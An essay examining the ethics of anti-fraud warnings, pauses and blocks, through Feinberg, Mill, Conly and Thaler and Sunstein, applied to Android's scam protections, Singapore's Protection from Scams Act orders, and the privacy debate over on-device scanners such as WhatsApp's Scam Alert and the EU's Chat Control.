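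Feinberg lists the defects that can make a choice less voluntary: incompetence, coercion, hidden manipulation such as post-hypnotic suggestion, ignorance, mistaken beliefs, and distorting circumstances such as exhaustion, strong emotion and severe time pressure. Hardly any choice is free of all these defects, so Feinberg asks only whether it is voluntary enough. His threshold rises with the size and likelihood of the harm, and with how hard the harm would be to undo. A friend may mention that a man is about to put the wrong jam on his toast, but if the man is about to put arsenic on his eggs, the friend must step in and find out whether he knows what it is.

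The woman on the phone passes parts of this test. She is competent, and nobody has threatened or hypnotised her. But if the caller is a fraudster, her choice fails the test because she is mistaken about who he is. Feinberg points out that an act can be voluntary under one description and not under another. She voluntarily taps "confirm", but she does not voluntarily give her savings to a thief, and the only way to prevent that is to interfere with the tap.

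Fear and hurry make it harder for a scam victim to notice her mistake, and she could lose her savings for good. By Feinberg's reasoning, the case for interrupting her is somewhat weaker where banks refund much of what victims lose, as British banks do, because the harm is easier to undo.

If the caller is a genuine employee, she may be just as hurried, because her account does mature today. But her beliefs are true, and a deadline alone does not make a choice defective. Feinberg mentions boxing officials, who have sixty seconds to reach a decision. Her state of mind could be the same in both calls. The calls differ in whether the man is telling the truth, and neither she nor her phone has that information.

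### What a pause adds to a warning

A warning corrects a false belief only if the recipient takes it in, and the caller can tell her to dismiss it immediately. A forced pause of thirty seconds also counters the time pressure, because she cannot obey him at once. A fraudster can wait it out, but his claim that every second counts may start to sound odd. Ending the call would treat the caller as a proven fraudster, so a pause is more appropriate when nobody yet knows whether he is one.

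Feinberg assumed that somebody would use the delay to find out whether the choice was voluntary, and for grave cases he imagined a tribunal. But nobody investigates during a pause on a phone, and when it ends the user may continue, whatever she believes. The pause only gives her a chance to investigate for herself, which is worth little if she has no means of doing so.

The comparison with the bridge is weaker here because the man on the bridge can check the danger himself by looking at the planks. The woman has to choose between two accounts of the facts, neither of which she can check from inside the call. One comes from a courteous man who knows her address and can answer her questions, and the other from a few lines on a screen, produced by software that may be wrong. Feinberg was willing to restrain mistaken people on the assumption that the rescuer knew the truth. Where the authorities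 had only a best estimate, he thought a dissenting biochemist should be free to take a drug they considered harmful. A scam detector also offers only an estimate, though few of its users are experts on fraud.

She can check the caller's claim by hanging up and ringing the number on her card. That takes longer than a thirty-second pause, so the pause helps most when it leads her to leave the call. Better evidence would help too. With the verified financial calls that Google announced in 2026, the phone checks through the bank's app whether the bank is really calling. If the bank is not, the case is close to Mill's example of a bridge already found to be unsafe. Google's feature then ends the call, but a phone could show the same fact during a pause instead, and "your bank is not calling you" is much harder to explain away than "this may be a scam".

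### Android's pause in financial apps

Android already has a pause that does not depend on a scam detector. According to Google, it begins when a user opens a participating financial app while sharing the phone's screen and talking to a number that is not in the user's contacts. The phone then shows a warning with a one-tap option to end the call and stop sharing the screen. A user who wants to carry on instead must wait thirty seconds.

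Google announced the British pilot in May 2025, with the banks Monzo, NatWest and Revolut. The protection comes on automatically for participating apps on phones with Android 11 or later. Pilots in Brazil and India followed, and Google extended the British scheme to most of the country's major banks. The American pilot began in December 2025. Android Authority's *Android's in-call scam protection goes live in the US* (2025) names JPMorganChase and the money-transfer service Cash App as the first to take part. Google says the British pilot helped "thousands of users" end calls that could have cost them a lot of money. It does not say how many people saw the warning or how many of the calls were genuine, so the number is weak evidence that pauses work.

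CyberInsider's *Android expands in-call scam protections to US fintech and banking apps* notes that the alert does not rely on the content of the call. A rule this simple hardly needs AI, although Google promotes it alongside its AI features.

The rule doesn't need the words because it relies on what people usually intend. Feinberg allowed interference with conduct that people rarely choose voluntarily and relatively often choose by mistake. Opening a bank account in front of a stranger is plausibly conduct of that kind, since few people would do it knowingly and fraudsters regularly talk victims into it. He also thought there were few clear cases, and Google has not given figures to show that this is one. The rule will sometimes interrupt a son helping his mother from a new phone.

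No software analyses what the correspondent says, so there is no listener for him to consent to. A fraudster also cannot escape the pause by choosing his words carefully, but he can avoid the conditions that trigger it. The woman in the example is not sharing her screen, so she would get no pause. If he wanted to guide her, he could still avoid a pause by dictating the account number or sending her to her laptop.

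A similar presumption underlies Android's bans on changing risky settings, or installing an app from outside the official store for the first time, during calls with unknown contacts. Each ban lasts only as long as the call, so the user can still decide to change the setting or install the app after hanging up, without a stranger giving instructions.

Another measure does not delay the user. Android blanks out login fields and payment screens while she is sharing her screen, and Pogorelec reports that Google extended this from apps to pages in the Chrome browser in October 2026. It helps against a fraudster who wants to read her details, but not against one who persuades her to send the money herself.

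### Libertarian paternalism

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein make a different argument, which does not depend on whether a choice is voluntary. In *Nudge* (2008) they defend "libertarian paternalism", the view that institutions may steer people towards choices that leave them better off by their own standards, provided they can easily choose otherwise. They approve of some cooling-off periods, such as the American rule that gives customers three days to cancel many door-to-door sales. They argue that such delays make most sense when people rarely face the decision and are likely to be emotional. Both conditions hold when a stranger rings a customer about their life savings.

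Camerer and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, express a similar idea as an inequality. Leaving aside the cost of running the scheme and its effect on companies' profits, a measure is worthwhile if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the share of people who would otherwise make a mistake, *B* is the average benefit to each of them, and *C* is the cost to each of the others. Suppose that a needless thirty-second wait costs a user the equivalent of 20 pence, and that the pause saves one victim in ten from losing £3,800, roughly the average loss in British fraud cases that begin by phone. Then *B* is £380, and the pause is worthwhile if more than about one interrupted user in 1,900 is being defrauded. Apart from the £3,800, these numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the chance that needless pauses teach people to ignore later ones. But it shows why even a trigger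 with many false alarms can be defensible when the interruption is short.

Feinberg would not accept this sum as a justification, because it weighs one person's sovereignty against other people's savings. A soft paternalist has to show that this woman may be mistaken, while a libertarian paternalist can concede that a user knows exactly what he is doing and still make him wait.

Friction can also benefit whoever designs it. Thaler later used the word "sludge" for friction that makes it harder for people to do what is good for them, as when a company makes a subscription difficult to cancel. A bank could slow down every customer moving savings to a competitor and describe the delay as fraud protection.

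### Whether a default pause is still an imposition

Mill gives opponents of the pause a good argument. In *On Liberty* he says that taxing alcohol solely to make it harder to obtain differs "only in degree" from banning it. A delay takes people's time as a tax takes their money, so on this view even a thirty-second delay would need the same kind of justification as a ban.

Thaler and Sunstein often reply to such complaints that some default is unavoidable. A switch does have to start either on or off, but a pause is avoidable, because a banking app can open as soon as the customer taps it.

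For a deceived user, the better reply is Mill's own, that the interference serves what she wants. But even a short pause imposes on an informed user who objects. Feinberg, adapting an argument by the philosopher Richard Arneson, suggests how a general rule might still be acceptable. If a rule exists to give most people a protection they want, as with the ban on duelling that nearly everyone is glad to have, the burden on the few who object is a by-product and the rule is not paternalistic. Most people would probably welcome an interruption when a stranger is watching them open their bank account.

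Feinberg adds, however, that a rule looks more paternalistic if its makers could obviously have accommodated the objectors without undue burden. A setting that turns the pause off would be easy to provide, but Google's announcements of the pause do not mention one. If users could switch it off in advance, when no stranger was on the line, the objection would be much weaker.

### How far "not really voluntary" can stretch

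A designer who dislikes what users do can always say that the users did not really choose it. Arneson's *Mill versus Paternalism* called an early version of Feinberg's principle "a very severe hedging" of Mill's ban on paternalism. By Feinberg's account, Arneson feared that any act based on a mistake would count as nonvoluntary and so lose its protection. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope, who defends hard paternalism under strict conditions, argues that Feinberg stretched soft paternalism to cover interference that is actually hard paternalism. The sliding threshold adds to the danger because the people who want to interfere are often the ones who estimate the risk.

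Feinberg conceded that in a 1971 article he had set the standard of voluntariness so high that soft paternalism would have differed little from hard paternalism in practice. In *Harm to Self* he distinguishes mistakes about facts from unusual values, so a person who cares more for adventure than for safety has not made a mistake that others may correct. A bad result also does not prove that a choice was defective, since a person can make a bet voluntarily and lose it.

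On this account, a bank cannot justify delaying a customer's cryptocurrency purchase merely because the customer is excited and may lose money. It has a much better case if a fake adviser has shown the customer invented profits, because the customer is then mistaken about the facts. Excitement and haste help explain why a deceived person may need more than a warning, but they should not justify a pause by themselves.

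Google would find it fairly hard to use Android's pause to single out purchases it considers foolish, because the pause's published conditions do not include the payee, amount or purpose of a payment. A model that looks for signs of manipulation in a conversation is easier to misuse, since charity appeals, sermons and lovers' quarrels can all contain urgent and emotional language. Keeping the interruption short also limits the damage if a designer wrongly decides that a user's choice is not her own. A pause delays her by half a minute, but software that refused to let her continue could take the decision away from her altogether.

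## The case for stopping people who reject a warning

Some fraud victims hear the warning, dismiss it and keep paying until their savings are gone. *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, a minister's speech to Singapore's Parliament (Sun, 2025), describes a 64-year-old woman who sent about S$400,000 over roughly two years to a man she had met online. He said he worked on an oil rig and would come to Singapore to marry her. The speech also describes a 33-year-old man who sent S$200,000 to a fake investment scheme, didn't believe his bank or the police, and then tried to borrow more from his parents. The police eventually convinced both victims, but too late to save the money.

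A thirty-second pause would probably have helped neither. A pause helps people who are acting in a hurry, and these two had plenty of time to think. They had also heard the truth from people with far more authority than a notice on a phone. Anyone who wanted to save their money had to stop them from sending it.

### Conly and the man with the antifreeze

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly defends using force to stop people who reject a warning in such cases. She imagines that the person next to her is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. She would tell him, and if he refused to believe her, she would grab his arm. She says that letting him drink out of respect for his decision would be "gratuitous cruelty". The two fraud victims resemble this man because they did not believe the people who told them the facts.

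A soft paternalist can agree with Conly about the antifreeze, because the man is mistaken about what is in his glass. But Conly goes further and argues that the usual case for liberty assumes people are well suited to running their own lives, while psychologists have shown that they often choose badly even by their own standards. Telling them the facts does not reliably help. Most smokers wish they did not smoke, yet about 20% of American adults still smoked when she wrote. She would therefore ban cigarettes to help people reach goals they already have.

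Conly also doubts that anyone can draw a firm line between informed and uninformed choices. A motorcyclist who rides without a helmet may know the accident figures and still not grasp what a brain injury would be like. Similarly, someone who reads a scam warning and thinks it is wrong has received the information but not accepted it. Conly drops the distinction and considers interference justified when its benefits to people outweigh its harms, including their distress at being overruled.

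By that test, stopping a person from sending her life savings to a thief is easy to justify. But stopping her from paying an honest builder is a pure loss, so Conly's view does not justify blocking on mere suspicion. It also does not clearly justify letting a phone company block anything, because Conly wants an elected government to pass general laws and explicitly does not want individuals interfering in one another's lives.

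In his 2013 review of *Against Autonomy*, Gerald Dworkin objects that Conly treats liberty as one good among many, which a government may trade for others. He reads Mill as saying that choosing for oneself is part of what makes a human life go well. Competent patients have the right to refuse treatment even when refusing will damage their health, and Dworkin doubts that weighing harms against benefits can explain that right.

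The objection is strong when a user suspects that her online lover is a fraud but values his company more than the money. Conly would have to show that this user is worse off by her own standards, and the user may not be. The objection is much weaker when the user has the facts wrong, as the woman with the oil-rig fiancé did, because she wanted a husband and the payments could not get her one.

Dworkin also thinks it unfair to punish people for being imprudent. But blocking a payment is not a punishment, and Dworkin allows for technical measures such as cars that will not start until the driver fastens the seat belt.

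### The money pays for other crimes

Another argument for blocking is that it protects people other than the victim. Her money goes to criminals, who can use it to defraud others. Mill's harm principle permits compulsion to prevent harm to others, so this argument would justify stopping even a user who knows exactly what she is doing.

The Star's *Elon Musk 'needed' her to save his business* (2026) reports a case that fits this argument well. "Charlie", a Singaporean in his seventies, put S$8,000, most of his savings, into a fake trading app on the advice of an online "trading mentor". He trusted her partly because she had sent him money to invest. According to the police, that money came from other victims, so Charlie was unknowingly handling stolen funds. An officer spent more than two weeks trying to convince him that he was being scammed, and then the police restricted his bank account.

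The argument is weaker when a victim sends only her own money. One payment adds little to a criminal group's income, and nobody can say which later victim it will harm. Dworkin favours a reading of the harm principle under which the law may forbid an act that does no harm by itself if leaving such acts legal would lead to harm. This partly answers the difficulty, because the question becomes whether stopping victims' payments in general would reduce fraud. It might if banks stopped thousands of them, but Sun conceded that Singapore's law might not significantly reduce the number of scams.

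Sun also pointed out that relatives, and sometimes the state, have to support victims who have lost everything. But relatives also pay for failed businesses and expensive divorces. If this kind of burden were enough to justify a block, the harm principle would protect very few financial decisions.

### Singapore's restriction orders

Singapore has the fullest legal test of these ideas. Its Protection from Scams Act 2025, in force since July 1 of that year, lets the police order banks to restrict the accounts of people about to pay a scammer. The orders restrict only banking, so the victim can still talk to the scammer. When the government introduced the bill, The Star's *Tough love to protect scam victims* (2024) called the measures "intrusive" and said they might be the first of their kind in the world.

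The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) sets out two conditions for an order. An officer must reasonably believe that the person will transfer money to a scammer, or withdraw or borrow money to benefit one. The order must also be necessary to protect that person, and the police may use it only when other efforts have failed. Sun gave an example in which the police may decide against an order because the victim agrees to let a trusted sibling monitor payments through a joint account. The director of the police's Commercial Affairs Department, or a deputy, must approve each order.

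Singapore's *Protection from Scams Act 2025* defines a scammer as a person whom an officer "has reason to believe" took part in a scam offence, so the officer does not need enough evidence to convict anyone.

By default, an order applies at seven major banks and stops outgoing transfers, the use of cash machines and all credit. The person can ask the police to release money for living expenses and bills. Each order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times, for a maximum of 180 days. It then lapses even if the victim is about to pay the scammer again. Sun gave a practical reason for this limit, that the police cannot look after someone indefinitely, and a moral one, that after this point "the responsibility must lie with the individual". Conly's reasoning doesn't obviously justify shifting responsibility at that point, since the loss would be just as bad after 180 days.

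Singapore is tougher on people who endanger others. Under a law Parliament passed in September 2026, the police can limit a person's use of banking or phone services for up to three years if they suspect the person will use those services to help scammers.

Victims and anyone who shares an account with them can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, for instance by showing that the supposed scammer is legitimate. The order stays in force during the appeal, and the commissioner's decision is final.

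Shanmugam (2026) told Parliament in *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* that the police had issued 12 orders by February 15, 2026. They had lifted one because the person was no longer at risk, two had ended after the maximum of five extensions, and nine were still in force. Ten of the 12 people had asked for money for daily expenses, and the police had approved their requests. By March 24 the total had reached 14, according to Mothership's *S'pore woman, 75, thought she was speaking to Elon Musk* (2026).

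There were only 12 orders in seven and a half months, about a third of the low end of the five to ten a month that Sun had predicted. Persuasion, or catching the fraud earlier, seems to work much more often. The Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026) describes a single two-month operation that disrupted more than 600 scams. Only three orders had ended, one because the person changed their mind and two because the time limit ran out, and that is too few to show whether a freeze changes minds.

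### The woman who was helping Elon Musk

The first person to receive an order was a 75-year-old woman. Since 2022, scammers had used AI on video calls to convince her that she was talking to Elon Musk and that he needed her money to save his company. She sent about S$600,000, mostly in amounts small enough to avoid attention. In April 2025, her bank flagged a transfer of S$67,000 and the police contacted her daughters, but she believed neither her daughters nor the police.

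The order took effect on July 10. The woman then contacted an estate agent to sell the family home, and when her husband of 50 years refused, she said she wanted a divorce. The police extended the order five times, and it ended on January 5, 2026. She still speaks to the man she believes is Musk. Her daughters are grateful for the order. They now manage her finances under a lasting power of attorney, a document in which a person chooses who will make decisions for them if they lose the capacity to do so.

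The order protected the money left in the bank until the family found a permanent arrangement, but it could not have stopped her from selling her own property. The case supports hard paternalism less than it seems to. The woman was diagnosed with psychosis in late 2025, and a soft paternalist can also protect someone whose illness distorts her choices. Her husband also had a stake in the savings, which came from a joint account and which the couple needed for his heart surgery.

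### Objections in Parliament

About 90% of respondents to the government's public consultation supported the plan, while a minority worried about autonomy and intrusion. In Parliament, the MP Hazel Poa argued that people have a right to decide what to do with their money and should be able to opt out of the scheme. Sun replied that orders are temporary and a last resort. This does not fully answer Poa's objection, because someone who opts out calmly, years before any scammer calls, is choosing about as voluntarily as anyone can. A better reply is that scammers would tell victims to opt out, but a delay of some weeks before an opt-out took effect would largely solve that problem.

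Other objections were that the orders are too blunt. They freeze joint accounts, even those where every holder must approve a payment, which Sun accepted are less risky. They also stop automatic bill payments. Banks told the government that finer restrictions, such as a spending limit, would require major changes to their systems. An opposition MP raised the matter again in *Speech by He Ting Ru On Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026). Goh (2026), in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, replied that finer restrictions were "not necessary for now", because people can already get money for legitimate purposes. But people still have to ask the police for that money, and they lose more freedom than their protection requires because the banks' systems weren't built to apply finer restrictions.

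The appeal is the weakest safeguard, since the police issue the order and the head of the police reviews it. When an MP suggested referring people automatically for independent legal advice, Sun said they were free to find their own.

Singapore offers a more independent appeal against decisions made by software. The September 2026 law allows a computer program, including an AI system, to issue orders against online scam content. Goh told Parliament that the head of the agency using the program is responsible for it and that people will assess cases where its confidence is lower. Anyone affected can go to an independent tribunal after an internal review. This gives owners of blocked websites access to a judge or magistrate, which people whose savings are frozen do not have. Goh defended the program's accuracy by noting that the police had received only six requests for review after more than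 70,000 website-blocking orders in 2026. This is weak evidence, because fraudsters have little reason to ask for a review.

### Calls that the bank says it is not making

Android's verified financial calls feature also blocks people, but it is much simpler to defend. The phone hangs up if the bank's app does not confirm a call that appears to come from the bank, or if the bank never calls from that number. According to Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls*, the feature works only for users who have signed in to a participating bank's official app, and it notifies them after the phone ends a call. Android Authority's *12 new security features coming to Android phones in 2026* (2026) names Revolut, Itaú and Nubank as the first banks to take part.

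Suppose a fraudster calls the woman with the savings account and makes her bank's number appear on her screen. She answers because she wants to talk to her bank. The bank knows whether it is calling her, so the phone can check with the bank without interpreting what the caller says. Hanging up on him does not defeat any of her aims, so the block is hardly paternalistic, as with Mill's bridge. The bank also has its own claim to stop strangers from using its number.

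Google says that the phone hangs up when the bank "can't confirm" the call, which could happen even if the bank hasn't denied making it. If the bank's system failed to register a real call, the phone might cut off a real employee. The customer could ring the bank back, so she would usually lose a few minutes. A fraudster can avoid the check by calling from a number with no link to the bank.

Google responds less strongly to similar evidence about personal contacts. Its fake call detection, which Kensinger and Schetrit introduced on Google's blog, can check with a contact's phone whether that person is calling. If the phone reports no call, the user sees a warning with advice to hang up, according to eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Android Fake Call Detection to Fight AI Voice Scams*. The user still decides whether to end the call.

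### What a model can decide during a call

A block is easier to defend if it is based on certainty, can be reversed, is decided by a human and carries a right of appeal. The police order and the verified call meet different combinations of these conditions.

| | Police restriction order | Verified financial call | Model acting alone during a call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty | An officer's reasonable belief after enquiries | The bank's record of its own calls | An estimate based on the conversation |
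| Reversibility | The police can release money or cancel the order early | The user can ring the bank at once | The user can call back, but may miss a deadline |
| Human decision-maker | A senior police officer | Nobody decides on the individual call | Nobody |
| Appeal | To the Commissioner of Police | Google's help page describes none | Only afterwards, if the company employs people to hear it |

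A defensible block does not need all four. Android can block without a responsible official because the evidence is good and a mistake is easy to correct. A freeze that may last six months depends on someone's judgement and disrupts a person's life, so it needs a responsible official and a proper appeal. A block is indefensible when it is based on a guess, does lasting damage, and leaves the person with nobody to complain to.

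The only safeguard a model that listens to a call can offer is that its intervention can be reversed. Even a score of 0.99 does not verify who the caller is, and no person can hear the user's side before the call ends. Charlie's case took an officer more than two weeks, while a fraudulent call may be over in twenty minutes. The company could let the user argue with the software instead, but Goh reports that scammers already coach victims on what to say to bank staff, and they would presumably coach them on what to say to the software too.

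Making the block reversible doesn't solve the problem either. If the user can restore the call with one tap, the block is only a short pause, and the victims who most need it, those who have already rejected a warning, will restore the call. Removing that option would mean overriding an adult's decision based on an estimate.

A model could be more useful by bringing in a person who can make enquiries. In the Musk case, the bank's alert brought in the police, who brought in the daughters, but nobody froze an account until months later. A phone could similarly send the bank a request to hold a large payment until staff had spoken to the customer. But the phone would have to share information about a private conversation with the bank, whereas the bank in the Musk case based its alert on a transfer it was already handling.

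## The case against letting AI judge private conversations

Defenders of warnings, pauses and blocks all accept that software may follow the woman's call if she agrees to it. Others think that software should not judge private conversations at all. They fear that once phones can judge what people say, a company or a government will use that ability for other purposes, though they don't claim that a scam warning harms her. Her consent does not answer this objection, because the risk extends to everyone who owns such a phone.

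### Scanning on the phone itself

Google previewed its call scanner in May 2024. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, called it "incredibly dangerous" and wrote that it "lays the path for centralized, device-level client-side scanning". Client-side scanning means checking content on the user's device, before the device encrypts it or after it decrypts it. Whittaker argued that it is a short step from spotting scams to spotting people who are seeking reproductive care. Some American states ban most abortions, and prosecutors there might well want such a detector.

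End-to-end encryption lets only the people in a conversation read it. Signal and WhatsApp use it, so they cannot read the messages they carry. A government that wants to search those messages in bulk has to do it on the phones at either end.

Three years earlier, fourteen cryptographers and security researchers had set out the detailed case against such searches in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They wrote mainly about scanners that report what they find to the authorities, which they called bulk interception. An ordinary American wiretap needs a warrant, and in 2020 it cost $119,000 on average. They counted the expense as a protection because it forces investigators to choose their targets. A scanner on every phone would remove both limits.

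### The argument from precedent

Whittaker's objection is an argument from precedent, which holds that accepting one use of a scanner makes later and worse uses easier. It mixes claims about technology with predictions about politics:

1. The scanner exists. Ordinary phones now carry software that can interpret a private conversation. This is a technical claim, and it is true.
2. Its target is a setting. With a different word list, model or set of instructions, the same software would look for something else. This is also a technical claim, and how true it is depends on the design.
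3. Governments or firms can change the setting. They have the technical means, because companies update phones remotely and governments can give companies orders. That they will do so is a political prediction.
4. Users cannot tell. This is a technical claim about a particular product, and a company can design a product that makes it false.

A general language model such as Google's Gemini Nano can judge almost any subject if given new instructions. A small model trained only to recognise scams would need retraining, but the company can deliver the retrained version as a routine update. Abelson and colleagues wrote that "only policy decisions" stop a scanner for illegal images from looking for other material that interests governments. A post on the Privacy Forum mailing list describes how a court or government might order Google to listen for "other things" and notify the authorities when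 they occur.

The claim that users cannot tell what a scanner is looking for is strongest for child abuse images, which were the usual reason for proposing scanners in 2021. Nobody can legally publish the images, and a published model might leak some of those it was trained on. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether somebody has added a photograph of a protest leader to the list of targets.

Abelson and colleagues cite Green Dam, a program that China required PC sellers to install in 2009. The authorities advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. The example shows that a scanner's declared purpose can be false, but it is weaker evidence that purposes expand over time, because researchers were already examining the program in 2009.

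### Whether it matters that nobody receives a report

The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi had campaigned against Apple's plan to scan photos, but he thought critics of Google's call scanner were wrong. His *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI* (nadim.computer, 2024) argues that Apple's scanner was dangerous because Apple built it to report people, whereas Google's alerts only the phone's owner. Phones have long sorted photos by face and filtered junk mail without scandal. Kobeissi calls the prediction of wider surveillance a slippery slope fallacy and asks for evidence that anyone plans it.

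Abelson and colleagues partly agree. They say that antivirus software and ad blockers protect the user, while client-side scanning "acts against the user". By that test, a scam warning belongs with antivirus software. But they also consider scanners that only ask users to reconsider an action, and they say their analysis holds whoever receives the notification. That claim is only partly convincing, because software that makes no reports can't falsely report anyone to the police. Even so, a criminal who took over the update system could still give a scam detector a new target, and fraudsters can study the detector on their own phones until their messages get past it.

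Kobeissi's distinction shows that the argument from precedent is missing a step. A phone that detected the word "abortion" would do little harm unless it also reported it or cut off the conversation. To turn Scam Detection into a surveillance tool, Google would have to add a reporting channel, and it could send the same kind of update to a phone that had never had a scam detector. The argument therefore depends on how much easier an existing scanner makes the change. The scanner probably helps somewhat, because engineers have already solved the hard problems and the public is used to the idea. The company also can't tell a court that it would have to build the scanner from scratch.

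### Apple's abandoned photo scanner

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for child abuse images if their owners used its cloud photo service. The phone would compute a perceptual hash of each photo, a short fingerprint that stays the same if somebody resizes the picture, and compare it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Only Apple's server could detect matches, and only once a device had about thirty of them. An Apple employee would look at low-resolution copies before anyone contacted the authorities. To stop a single government from adding political images, Apple would use a fingerprint only if child protection bodies in two jurisdictions had supplied it.

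Abelson and colleagues objected that these limits were policies that Apple could change under pressure. It could lower the threshold of thirty matches, and two friendly governments, such as Russia and Belarus, could submit the same list. Apple had already moved its Chinese users' cloud data to centres controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. False matches were also easy to create. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, people had made harmless pictures whose fingerprints matched those of other images.

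Apple delayed the launch and later abandoned the plan, a decision covered in a December 2022 post that Tsai (2025) links to in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*. In 2023 Apple's director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, defended the decision with the critics' own argument, that scanning for one type of content makes bulk surveillance possible. Because Apple never switched the scanner on, nobody knows whether governments would have tried to change its targets. The critics can point out that Apple came to agree with them, but their opponents can reply that public protest stopped the first step, so a slide into bulk surveillance was not very likely.

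A second scanner from the same announcement is more informative, because Apple did release it. It detects nudity in pictures that children send or receive. Apple planned to tell parents when a child under thirteen went ahead and viewed or sent such a picture, but dropped those alerts before release. As the critics would expect, Apple has since extended the scanner to videos and FaceTime calls, and offers a version to adults. But the scanner still doesn't report anyone automatically, which is the change they feared most.

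### The European Union's child abuse regulation

Europe is a better source of evidence, because governments there did ask for client-side scanning. In May 2022, nine months after Apple's announcement, the European Commission proposed a law against online child sexual abuse that critics nicknamed "Chat Control". Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the draft included scanning end-to-end encrypted messages on users' devices. According to Abelson and colleagues, the EU had been pushing for such scanning since July 2020, so Apple's plan did not create the demand. The European Parliament rejected the idea, and the member states also rejected it after years of negotiation.

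A temporary regulation lets companies scan messages voluntarily. The provider makes that choice, whereas WhatsApp users decide for themselves whether to turn on Scam Alert. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo as companies that scan messages this way. The preamble to the *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) acknowledges that such scanning interferes with the privacy rights of every user, including those who have done nothing suspicious.

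The EU introduced its interim rules on voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse in 2021 and extended them in 2024. They lapsed on April 3, 2026, when the institutions could not agree on another extension. That July, the EU restored them until April 3, 2028. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* reports that Parliament added an exclusion for end-to-end encrypted messages, so the rules do not cover WhatsApp chats.

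Negotiators are still arguing about the permanent law. The Commission and the Council, which represents the member states, want to make voluntary scanning permanent. Parliament would allow searches only for known abuse images, aimed at particular suspects and approved by a judge. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) reports that at least nine governments also want to let providers look for grooming, in which an adult befriends a child online in order to abuse them. Software can find known images by comparing digital fingerprints, but to find grooming it has to interpret conversations, as a scam detector does.

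*Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) describes an October Council note that still limited voluntary scanning to messages without end-to-end encryption. But a document leaked on December 1 shows that Ireland, which chairs the Council, has proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning. Reuter reported on December 2 that the two sides still had no deal, with the next round of talks due on December 8. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, writes in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

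The critics were right about the political pressure. A temporary exemption may become permanent, and a protection that negotiators had provisionally agreed on is in doubt again. Abelson and colleagues also feared that people would struggle to resist a scanner's expansion once it existed, but the record contradicts this. The push for compulsory scanning of encrypted messages failed, and voluntary scanning lost its legal basis for more than three months because legislators disagreed.

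This law matters for protective AI, even though none of it is about fraud, because Scam Alert has already put a model that interprets messages inside an encrypted app. If the EU permitted client-side scanning for grooming, Meta would already have much of the technology it needed.

### The scanning power in Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain went further than the EU by passing a law that can apply to private encrypted messages. Under section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can order a service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse content, whether users share it publicly or privately. Ofcom can also order a company to do its best to develop such technology. The power covers terrorist content only when it is shared publicly, and it does not cover fraud.

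Signal and WhatsApp said they would rather leave Britain than weaken their encryption. In September 2023 a minister, Lord Parkinson, told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was technically feasible and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. The government kept the power in the bill, which became law the following month.

By late 2026 the power had been on the statute book for three years. Ofcom can use it only with technology that meets accuracy standards approved by ministers, and it consulted on those standards between December 2024 and March 2025. Parliament legislated for a scanner before a suitable product existed, which supports the prediction that governments will want to use scanners. The British case also gives a reason to worry about benign scanners, because a company that runs a scam detector inside an encrypted app will find it harder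 to argue that on-device scanning is not feasible, although recognising a scam message is a different task from recognising an abuse image.

### How WhatsApp's Scam Alert works

Meta published the design of Scam Alert in August 2026, and it reads like a reply to this argument. Meta does not deny that the phone now has a scanner on it, but tries to ensure that the scanner cannot report anyone and that nobody can secretly change what it looks for.

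The model runs on the phone, and according to Meta, neither the content of a message nor the fact that the model flagged it reaches WhatsApp's servers unless the user chooses to report it. The argument from precedent leaves out the step in which a private judgement reaches the authorities, and this design blocks that step. A false alarm therefore cannot by itself lead to a police report.

Meta also says it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Researchers can run the same model on test messages and see whether it reacts to anything other than scams. Users can switch on a log that shows which messages the model flagged and which version flagged them. These measures counter the claim that users cannot tell what a scanner is looking for. The scanner's target is also harder to change than a setting, because a small model that has learned only to recognise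 scams would need new weights to detect anything else.

A public ledger makes it hard to replace those weights secretly. Before releasing a version, Meta computes a hash of each file. Unlike Apple's fingerprints for photos, these hashes change completely if anybody alters a single character. Meta lists them in a manifest and sends a hash of the manifest to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which signs it with a key that Meta doesn't hold. The signed entry then goes on a ledger that allows additions but no changes or deletions. The phone checks the signature, finds the entry on the ledger and compares the downloaded files with the manifest. If any check fails, the phone doesn't load the model. Meta can still change what the model looks for, but everyone can see that it has released a new version.

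A government might want to target one journalist's phone rather than everyone's. To prevent this, Meta sends each download request through a relay that removes the phone's internet address and cannot read the request. WhatsApp's server can read the request but receives only the relay's address, and an anonymous credential proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of the app. When Meta tests several versions of a model, each phone assigns itself to a group at random. The groups have a minimum size, and Meta can enlarge but not shrink them. A company or government therefore cannot change the setting for one chosen person.

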